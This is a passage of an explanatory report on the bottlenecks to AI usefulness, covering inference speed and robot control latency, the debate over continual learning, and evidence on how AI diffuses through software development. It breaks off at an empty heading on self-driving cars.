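The gain from speculative decoding can disappear on a busy server, where the processor has no idle time. *AgentSpec* (2026) measured a speed-up of more than 2.5 times for a single stream, but with batches of more than 32, speculative decoding was slower than the ordinary method. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that larger batches also reduced the gain for a model with about 400 billion parameters, but increased it for one with 8 billion. In *Speculative Decoding* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested several versions on widely used serving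 software and found that checking took up most of the time, leaving real gains well below the theoretical limit.

Using a smaller model is a simpler way to reduce response time, but it can be less capable. According to Willison's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), OpenAI's very fast coding model was a smaller version of its main one and couldn't read images at launch.

Customers can also pay more to run the same model faster. When Anthropic launched a fast mode in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for text that arrived about 2.5 times faster, as Willison noted in *Claude* (2026). That came to $150 per million output tokens. Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*, now lists $40 for a speed-up of up to 2.5 times on Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. According to the guide, the gain is mainly in writing speed, not in the time before the first token.

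Specialised chips give the largest speed-ups. Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on processors the size of a whole silicon wafer (Cerebras, 2026). The technology site tbreak reports that this is up to 14 times the standard speed and that OpenAI offers the faster service only as a limited preview.

Making a model write 14 times faster speeds up the whole job by less, because other steps, such as running programs and opening files, also take time. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* reports a 5.6-fold speed-up, with no loss of quality, in the company's own test on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. If the model wrote at the full 14 times the speed, Amdahl's law implies that writing had taken about 88% of the original time. The other 12% would then make up about 65% of the new total, so even faster chips would add little until the other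 steps sped up too.

### Robots that move while they think

A robot that takes 50 movement commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. If its model takes 100 milliseconds to respond, five command intervals pass before the answer arrives, and by then the scene it was based on has changed.

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, lists estimated delays for π0, a robot model from Physical Intelligence:

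| Where the model runs | Delay in milliseconds | Full control steps that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip next to the robot | 3 | 0 |
| Consumer graphics card next to the robot | 31 | 1 |
| Chip carried by the robot | 53 | 2 |
| Data-centre chip reached over 4G | 73 | 3 |
| Slow cloud service reached over 4G | 273 | 13 |

These estimates come from the chips' theoretical speeds, and real systems are slower. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) measured 80 milliseconds for its own model on the same type of consumer card. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured 76 milliseconds for π0.5, the successor to π0. Their complete system took 139 milliseconds on a mobile robot, including about 42 for network communication, image resizing and other steps outside the model.

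Most developers deal with this by having the model predict many movements at once, which they call action chunking. In Black and colleagues' tests, π0.5 planned 50 movements, or one second of motion, and the robot carried out about half of them before switching to a new plan. The simplest robots stop and wait for the next plan. The pauses waste time and change how the robot moves, so it encounters situations missing from its training.

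If the robot keeps moving while the model computes a new plan, the old and new plans may not fit together. For example, the old plan might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. By the time the new plan is ready, the arm is already moving up, and switching would make it jerk violently. Averaging the two plans is no better, because the averaged path may run straight into the obstacle.

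### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes each new plan continue the old one. It resembles inpainting, in which an image model fills in the missing part of a picture so that it matches what is already there. With a delay of six commands, it works like this:

- The first 6 movements of the new plan must match the old plan, because the robot will have made them before the new plan is ready.
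- The method steers the next 19 toward the old plan, but less strongly the further ahead they are.
- The last 25 are free, since the old plan doesn't reach that far.

The model starts with random numbers and refines them into movements in five rounds. In each round, the method measures how much the draft differs from the old plan and moves it closer to that plan. Developers don't have to retrain the model, but the extra calculation raises its delay from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

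The researchers ran 480 trials on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They also added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Robots that stopped to wait got steadily slower as the delays grew, and those that averaged their plans shook so badly that a safety stop shut them down. Real-time chunking did as well with the added delays as without them. It also completed tasks sooner than stopping to wait did, even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes.

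All three researchers work at Physical Intelligence, and none of the six tasks involved a fast-moving object. Agouzoul's independent comparison in simulation, which used a smaller model called SmolVLA, was less favourable. Real-time chunking succeeded about 75% of the time without delay and about 20% with a delay of 20 steps. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Black and colleagues tested delays only up to about 16 steps. Their robots also replaced each plan halfway through, while Agouzoul's carried out all 50 movements in each plan.

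In Agouzoul's tests, a small extra network that corrects every movement using the latest camera image performed best at longer delays. Its success rate fell only from about 70% to 58%.

*VLASH* (2025) objects that real-time chunking adds to the delay it is meant to manage. Black and colleagues' own figures show an increase of 28%, Agouzoul measured 16%, and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measured 79%, so the increase depends heavily on the model and the hardware. *FutureRTC* (2026) reports jerky motion with both real-time chunking and VLASH, though it too promotes an alternative.

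Other researchers have tried to shorten the delay itself. *FlashVLA* (2026) makes the step that generates movements up to 20 times faster. It found that this step takes 75% of π0.5's response time, so the whole response could become about 3.5 times faster. But *Same Path, Less Time* found that reading the images and the instruction took 55% of the time, in which case the same improvement would make the response only about 1.75 times faster. *RAVEL* (2026) refines upcoming movements continuously and updates its reading of the scene separately, so the robot doesn't have to wait for both.

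### A slow planner and a fast controller

Agouzoul's correcting network is one way to divide the work between a large model and a small one. Figure's *Helix*, a 2025 description of a humanoid's control system, takes the idea further. A large model interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a small one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third layer that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The large model can then take more than a tenth of a second to respond without the robot falling over. The drawback is that the fast model has to be small, and *VLASH* warns that this may limit how many tasks it can do.

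Anthropic's robot tests show why some such division is necessary, but also that speed alone isn't enough. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second, while a chat model manages 0.2 to 0.4, which is at least 200 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation whenever a model was thinking, but even with the delay removed, the models never got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

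Response time was therefore not what held the models back on that task. But when the models instead wrote a program to control a four-legged robot, several of them balanced it for nearly two seconds, the longest the test was meant to show. A program can react many times a second even if the model took a minute to write it.

### Why slow robots can still be useful

Waiting for the model can't explain most of the speed gap that Rivière and Denain found between robots and people. In Black and colleagues' setup, a robot that has to wait for the model moves for 500 milliseconds and then stops for about 90. Removing the wait would make it about 18% faster. A robot five times slower than a person would still be more than four times slower without the wait, because it moves cautiously and has to retry.

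Rivière and Denain also don't think slowness matters much for most housework. If a robot takes half an hour to fold the laundry while its owner is out, it still saves the owner time. More speed wouldn't help with transfer either, since a robot that can't cope with an unfamiliar kitchen would still fail there if it were faster.

Speed matters more when something else sets the pace. Figure's humanoid took about four times as long as a worker to sort packages from a conveyor belt. Running the robot for longer hours doesn't help, because a belt moving at a worker's pace would need about four of them. Cooking has deadlines too. A robot took 2.5 times as long as a person to make a peanut butter sandwich, which is fast enough, but a robot that fumbles while pasta is boiling can't undo the overcooking.

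### Which uses can't wait

A robot's slowest reaction time is the time between two looks at the scene plus the delay before it can act on the second. With 25 commands between looks and a delay of 139 milliseconds, that is about 640 milliseconds, longer than the 450 milliseconds a dropped glass takes to fall one metre to the floor. If the robot took a new look as soon as it finished each plan, its slowest reaction time would be about 280 milliseconds, and the glass would already have fallen nearly 40 centimetres. Real-time chunking smooths the robot's motion but doesn't help it notice anything sooner.

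A fast correcting network might compensate for slow response times. On simulated tasks that included throwing, catching and balancing, Agouzoul's best method succeeded more than 90% of the time with a delay of eight steps, compared with less than 40% for robots that only switched plans. But the simulations were two-dimensional and gave the robot exact positions, which a robot using a camera would have to estimate.

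A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 3 metres in 100 milliseconds and more than 1.5 kilometres during a minute of reasoning. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers, so their makers have evidently found ways for the cars to steer without waiting for such slow reasoning.

In written conversation, an AI system that generates 80 tokens a second produces about 64 words a second, 16 times faster than most people read. Spoken conversation allows less delay, because people usually answer each other within about a fifth of a second. In that time, a system can generate 16 tokens of reasoning at 80 tokens a second, or 150 tokens at 750 a second. Even at the higher speed, 5,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer would cause a silence of nearly seven seconds.

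| Use | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short written replies | Removed | Models write faster than people read |
| Spoken answers to hard questions | Standing | Reasoning takes seconds, even on the fastest chips |
| Office tasks while the user waits | Displaced | On fast chips, steps other than writing take most of the time |
| Driving | Bypassed | Cars don't wait for long reasoning before they steer |
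| Careful handling, such as lighting a match | Bypassed | The robot keeps moving while the model thinks |
| Catching a falling object | Standing | The object may land before a large model responds |
| Overnight coding, or housework while the owner is out | Bypassed | Nobody is waiting |

Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool similarly recommends paying for speed during live debugging and using the standard speed for long tasks that run unattended.

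Some work may run overnight only because people have arranged it around slow models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* says the company's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. OpenAI expects the faster service to allow several rounds in a working day. If so, slow responses limit even research that didn't seem to need fast ones. The gain will be largest for experiments that consist mostly of a model writing and reasoning, since a faster model won't shorten an experiment that spends eight hours training another model by much.

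## Is learning on the job the missing ability?

An AI model may make the same mistake on its hundredth day in a job as on its first. Many researchers think the main thing now holding AI back is that models lack continual learning, the ability to learn from experience while in use and retain what they learn. Developers can't buy this ability the way they can order more chips.

### Patel's argument

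Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, based the claim on his own work. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking clips and writing essays with him. He rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. The models didn't improve in this way, however often he rewrote their instructions.

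Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and writing more detailed instructions for the next student, and nobody would learn to play that way. He found that a model started making good suggestions after he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay for it, but it kept none of that improvement in the next session.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies that the training would cover only the way her laboratory prepares its slides, while a job requires a hundred such judgements a day. People learn to make them without a separate training program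 for each.

Other researchers see a similar gap but disagree about its size. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, expects "some major update to how we do algorithms for LLMs" and thinks a solution will take three to five big papers. Sutton goes further and says language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Amodei, however, said in August 2025 that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems".

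### Why a finished model stays the same

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives a definition that covers two ways of learning:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *s* is what the system keeps outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, *e* is new experience, and *U* is the update rule. Companies normally freeze *θ* when they release a model, so only *s* can change. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, the software has stored the name in a separate database and added it to the model's context.

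Changing *θ* is hard because new training destroys old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers described in 1989. Suppose a toy model with two parameters answers question A with their sum and question B with the first parameter alone, and the right answers are 2 and 3. After training on A, both parameters are 1. Training on B then raises the first to 3 but doesn't change the second, which B doesn't use, so the model's answer to A is now 4. Values of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but the model won't find them by training on B alone.

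Developers therefore mix some older data with the new when they update a model, to reduce forgetting. Transformer writes that they have to retrain the model on everything it already learned, but one of its readers rightly objected that this is an exaggeration, because developers can continue training the existing model.

Companies also have reasons to keep the parameters fixed. If every user's feedback changed the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that safety tests might stop being valid if a model keeps learning after release. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) similarly argues that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single unchanging model. A company might therefore hold back a method for continual learning even if it worked.

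### Long context and written memory

The simplest way for a model to use experience is to keep the whole history in its context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with more elaborate memory systems.

In one of the six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. A system that needs 12 queries scores 20%, while one that has learned the layout and needs 3 gets 80%. Halfway through, the database changes, so the system has to discard some of what it learned.

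To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers also ran each system without any memory of earlier questions. If *r*₀ is its average score without experience, *r*₁ its score with experience and *r*ₘₐₓ the highest possible score, then:

gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

A system that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
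|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Summarises the history when it gets long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Stores memories and retrieves relevant ones (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Keeps the full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Writes its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Updates a playbook after each question (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
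| Writes its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the playbook, but Mem0 gained as much as plain context with the same model, and most of the figures are uncertain by 3 to 9 points. Their finding that even the best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement matters more for Patel's claim. Systems often persisted in early mistakes after feedback had exposed them. Each sequence had only tens of problems, and the researchers didn't test methods that change a model's parameters.

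*Continual Learning Exam* uses 120 longer tasks, each made up of five linked professional assignments. A system has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant first works out which bug fixes affect a chip, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, patch the design and write a notice to customers. The systems could keep notes and skills, but their parameters stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

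These scores are weaker evidence of a learning problem than they seem. A system that learned nothing between assignments, but had a fixed 75% chance of passing each one it reached, would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete all five in 24% of tasks. That is almost exactly what happened. But the assignments get harder, so a system that learned something could also have a steady pass rate. Telling the two apart would require a run that starts each assignment with no memory.

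The grading is also strict, since a system must meet all of an assignment's roughly 27 requirements to pass. If it met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 44% of assignments. Many failures may therefore come from unreliability, which better memory wouldn't necessarily fix.

### Changing the parameters

Developers who want experience to change the model itself can retrain it periodically. A popular, inexpensive method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn it into a book on a different subject.

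Some developers now retrain their models on data from everyday use. PhAI Labs (2026), which makes software for biomedical researchers, turns the researchers' requests and corrections into practice tasks. It uses these first to improve the model's instructions and tools, then to train the model by reinforcement learning. The company tested three of these cycles on a model with 4 billion parameters, so the test gives little evidence about whether a much larger model could keep improving this way for months.

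A more ambitious approach is to update parameters during use. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model and updates the small network's parameters when the input is surprising. In November 2025 Google researchers published Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly to absorb new information and others change slowly to preserve old information. Their test model, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

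A model can forget less without learning well. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers in the field spent years on the wrong problems. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. But even if forgetting were completely cured, the problem Patel noticed with his editors would remain, which is how to improve a lot from a little feedback.

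### The case that notes are enough

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He calls continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers. He thinks larger language model systems will develop something indistinguishable from human learning, so nobody needs to solve continual learning separately.

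The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Patel's examples in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He suggests that if a model starts writing well after seeing a few corrected paragraphs, Patel could save a set of corrections and supply it at the start of every session. Patel had also complained that Claude Code undid improvements to a program because its summary left out the reason for them. Mowshowitz suggests recording the reason in the program itself, as human programmers do. In response to the saxophone example, he argues that a teacher of AI can send the same student back in the same mental state as often as needed, and that the student can write a program to control a robot that plays.

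He also argues that Patel compares a few weeks of tinkering with the years people spend training a doctor or an employee. Firms haven't made that kind of investment in AI, partly because a better model may soon make it worthless. He expects they would make it if progress slowed.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thinks ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks. He thinks models are worse than humans at judging whether they have done well and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree and models are improving on both. He also thought that something else limited models on most useful tasks, such as general confusion during long programming jobs.

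How far notes can replace learning depends partly on how much there is to remember. Suppose an editor reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day. Over six months, or about 125 working days, that comes to 2.5 million words (roughly 3 million tokens). Several models can hold 1 to 2 million tokens in context, and larger context windows or careful selection could close this gap. However, Baseten (2026), an AI hosting company, points out that the memory needed for context grows in proportion to its length and can exceed the memory used by the model's parameters.

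Size may not be the only difficulty. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues, in its author's comments, that reading more context helps a model choose among ideas already within its reach but can't give it an idea far beyond that reach. If so, notes might be enough to teach a model a podcaster's preferences but not a new branch of science. One practical advantage of notes is that a new model can read its predecessor's, while a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was made for.

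Events since June 2025 count against the broadest version of Patel's claim. If the lack of continual learning had been the main limit on how widely people used AI, Anthropic's revenue could hardly have grown thirteenfold in a year while its models still didn't learn on the job in Patel's sense. His claim still stands for replacing whole employees, which models mostly still can't do. In programming, though, developers have worked around much of the lack of continual learning, because the code and its comments preserve a written record of the work.

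### The dated predictions

| Who | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario | 50% chance of flexible learning during use | End of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | 50% chance that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning "may" arrive | 2030 to 2035 |

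In December 2025 Patel also predicted that a laboratory would "probably" release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. One candidate is Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October with what it calls active memory. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said this could carry information across "days, weeks, months", as Griffin (2026) reports in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*. But remembering a user's plans doesn't show that the model gets better at its work. Another candidate is Grok 4.2, which xAI advertised as having "rapid learning" with weekly improvements, but *AGI Progress Journal* found no published scores to support the claim.

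Anthropic's Fable is the best match. According to Snorkel AI, which helped create *Continual Learning Bench*, Anthropic used the benchmark at the launch to show that Fable did better than systems built on Opus or Sonnet. Anthropic had trained the model to draw general rules from experience and manage its own memory. None of the three features is called "continual learning", so Patel's prediction hasn't literally come true, but he was right that companies would sell early, partial versions.

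It is too early to check his range of 5 to 10 years. Douglas's forecast looks wrong, given that the best gain in June was 25% and systems failed often in October. He could still defend it, because he didn't say what would be "satisfying".

Kokotajlo's earlier date depends on AI taking over AI research and then speeding up the search for a solution. Patel finds this implausible because the automated researcher, without even a child's ability to learn, would have to discover an algorithm that has eluded people for decades. But a system can help invent an ability it lacks, just as chess programmers built machines that played far better than they did. Patel's objection is stronger if the research requires months of learning from failed experiments, since the system would then need the ability from the start.

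### AGI as a profile of abilities

Someone who defines AGI by a list of abilities can score memory separately and see how much of the remaining gap it explains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, adapts human tests for each, and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, with an especially serious weakness in storing long-term memories.

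On this measure, continual learning can't be the only missing ability. Perfect long-term memory storage would add at most 10 points, so GPT-5 would still score no more than 67%. But averaging hides bottlenecks. A system that got full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember yesterday's work. If a job needs all ten abilities, as the weak-link view suggests, the lowest score matters more than the average.

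In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it can't show whether newer models have closed the gap. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances that might be needed into routine engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the transformer. Mowshowitz's guess about learning like a human falls in the middle group.

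Other definitions don't require learning on the job. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met a definition the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. The article also says that today's models don't "adapt to your preferences over months". Forrester didn't move the goalposts, since it kept its old standard, but a buyer who took "AGI" to mean a replacement for an employee would be disappointed.

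### A six-month trial

Asawa and colleagues compare a system with experience to the same system without it, which would be a good basis for a decisive test. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison over five sequences of 100 tasks, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies how earlier work affects later machine-learning research. Testing Patel's claim would also require human participants, since he compares models with employees.

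An independent team could choose 20 white-collar jobs at random after the developers had finished their system. In each job, the system and a newly hired person would work for six months with the same manager and the same feedback, and engineers could not build special training for the job. At the end, the system, the person, a fresh copy of the system and another new hire would all do the same tasks, and judges would compare their work without knowing who had done it. The team would also repeat some early tasks to check for forgetting.

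The system should match the experienced person's work and also improve as much with experience. If new hires score 40 out of 100 and experienced ones score 70, people make half of the possible improvement. A system that starts at 60 and reaches 70 makes only a quarter, so it does the job equally well but hasn't shown that it learns like a person. Success in all 20 jobs would give 95% confidence that the system could meet both standards in at least 86% of such jobs.

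If a system with fixed parameters passed, developers would have worked around the problem, as Lambert and Mowshowitz expect, but if only systems that change their parameters passed, developers would have solved it. The developer could also release a better model within the six months, so the team should switch to it partway through and check that what the old model learned carries over. If it doesn't, an employer would have to start the training again with every upgrade.

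## What stands between a capable model and its use

Even a system that matched experienced employees in such a trial might take years to spread through firms and households, a process economists call diffusion. Some researchers expect slow diffusion to hold AI back however good the models get. Others think firms would use AI far more if it could do the work.

### Slow diffusion or missing abilities

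The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will diffuse slowly. They separate four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process through which adoption grows. Diffusion may require changes to firms, customs and laws, and better models don't speed up those changes.

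According to a guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, because earlier software had already made the easy improvements. Regulation or other outside limits often keep the real bottlenecks in place. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically. The product change therefore increased use of an ability that already existed, though GPT-5 was also a better model.

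Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He borrows the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy at once, so an AI system with the same abilities should be able to as well. Patel thinks the AI would be even easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. It would also spare employers the difficulty of telling good applicants from bad ones, since every copy of a tested model is the same. Since firms hire people all the time, he concludes that only missing abilities can explain why they don't hire AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

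The comparison with immigrants supports Patel's argument less than it seems to. Unlike immigrants, AI systems don't fit into the contracts, insurance and management that firms built for people. Some skilled immigrants also face delays. For example, a surgeon who trained abroad often has to repeat years of training before operating in the United States, however good she is. Patel's argument is more convincing for work that needs no licence, such as programming or marketing.

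Reliability complicates the dispute because each side can cite it as support. In a mid-2024 post in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that models were already capable enough for many assistants' tasks but too unreliable to make good products. Errors compound, as in the 20-step runs described earlier, so a 2% error rate per call would make a flight-booking agent that calls a model dozens of times too unreliable to use. Patel could fairly call that a missing ability. The real disagreement is about organisation and regulation.

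Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, and Prospect reports that they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. Patel expects firms to adopt AI labour quickly once it matches human workers, but doesn't expect such AI soon either, so both forecasts could fit events for years. A better test is to track how much firms gain from a model that stays the same. Those gains should keep growing as firms change how they work if organisation is the limit. If the limit is the model's ability, they should level off early, then jump when a better model arrives, even in firms that have changed nothing.

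### More code than releases

Software is the best place to look for such evidence, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records and traces in public projects to find out when each developer adopted an AI tool. They then compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

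The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
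| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers explain this with a weak-link formula in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The best fit gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, with a weight of 75% on the previous stage and 25% on human effort. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3 in the earlier formula, so if human effort stays fixed, each stage can produce at most 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.6, times as much as before, no matter how much code it receives.

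This estimate is only suggestive, as the researchers stress, because they fitted two numbers to five results, all from autocomplete. Agents raised output at the middle stages more than that fit predicts. They were probably also doing some of the later work, such as preparing whole pull requests, which would move the bottleneck closer to release.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions roughly doubled. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of the app stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

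Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't separate. The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may be struggling to get noticed because people's attention hasn't grown. Because a larger share of the new apps failed to find any audience, they also rule out the idea that these apps served small groups of users better, but the larger share doesn't justify that conclusion. If launches doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share reaching 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching 10 would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200.

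### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

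To estimate AI's part in this, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They call their results an upper bound for the industry because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

Code review changed more than the target showed:

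| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. As in the earlier example of programmers who could check only eight fixes a day, faster coding had made review the bottleneck. The company dealt with this mainly by letting more code through without human review. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage, such as code that nobody understands, wouldn't show up in that figure.

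Review is partly a rule that firms apply to everyone. Colleagues reviewed 89% of pull requests when people still wrote nearly all the code, and this company raised its output by relaxing the rule. This counts against a reply Patel could make, that people have to review AI's code only because AI makes mistakes.

The study also comes close to testing what happens when a model stays the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and roughly doubled after nine months of use. That looks like people learning to work differently, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But better models came out during the same months. When He and colleagues tried to measure their effect, a fake release date in August 2025 appeared to have as much effect as the real ones, so the data can't show how much of the gain came from the models.

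Other organisations have kept more human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no traces of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it.

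AI reviewers haven't solved the problem of handling so many pull requests either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the results don't suggest that this was enough. Developers also have to check whether the AI's comments are right.

### What adoption surveys can show

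Outside software, the evidence comes mostly from surveys, where a change in a question's wording can look like a change in AI use. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and just under 10% said yes in August 2025. It then began asking about AI use in any business function, including office work such as marketing. On this broader question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. Comparing the earlier 10% with the 22% would greatly overstate the growth.

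McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than the year before. That share counts small and large effects alike, so AI's effect on profit could have grown without raising it. The survey also relies on what managers say about their own firms and has no comparison group. McKinsey has a financial interest in the subject because it sells advice on adopting AI.

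| Finding | Best reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' workload doubled | Displaced bottleneck | Writing sped up more than people could check |
| Commits rose far more than releases | Probably a displaced bottleneck | Later stages still need people, though some of the extra code may be worth little |
| Few people chose reasoning models | Slow adoption | Use rose when the product chose for them |
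| Use of new apps stayed flat | Either | The apps may be weak, or users may not find them |
| AI raised output little in older code | Either | Models may cope badly with it, or it may need older tools |
| The share of firms reporting an effect on profit didn't rise | Either | Firms may be slow to reorganise, or agents may fail too often |

The clearest cases of a displaced bottleneck come from software, where AI is most capable. Elsewhere, the figures can't refute Patel.

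### Self-driving cars

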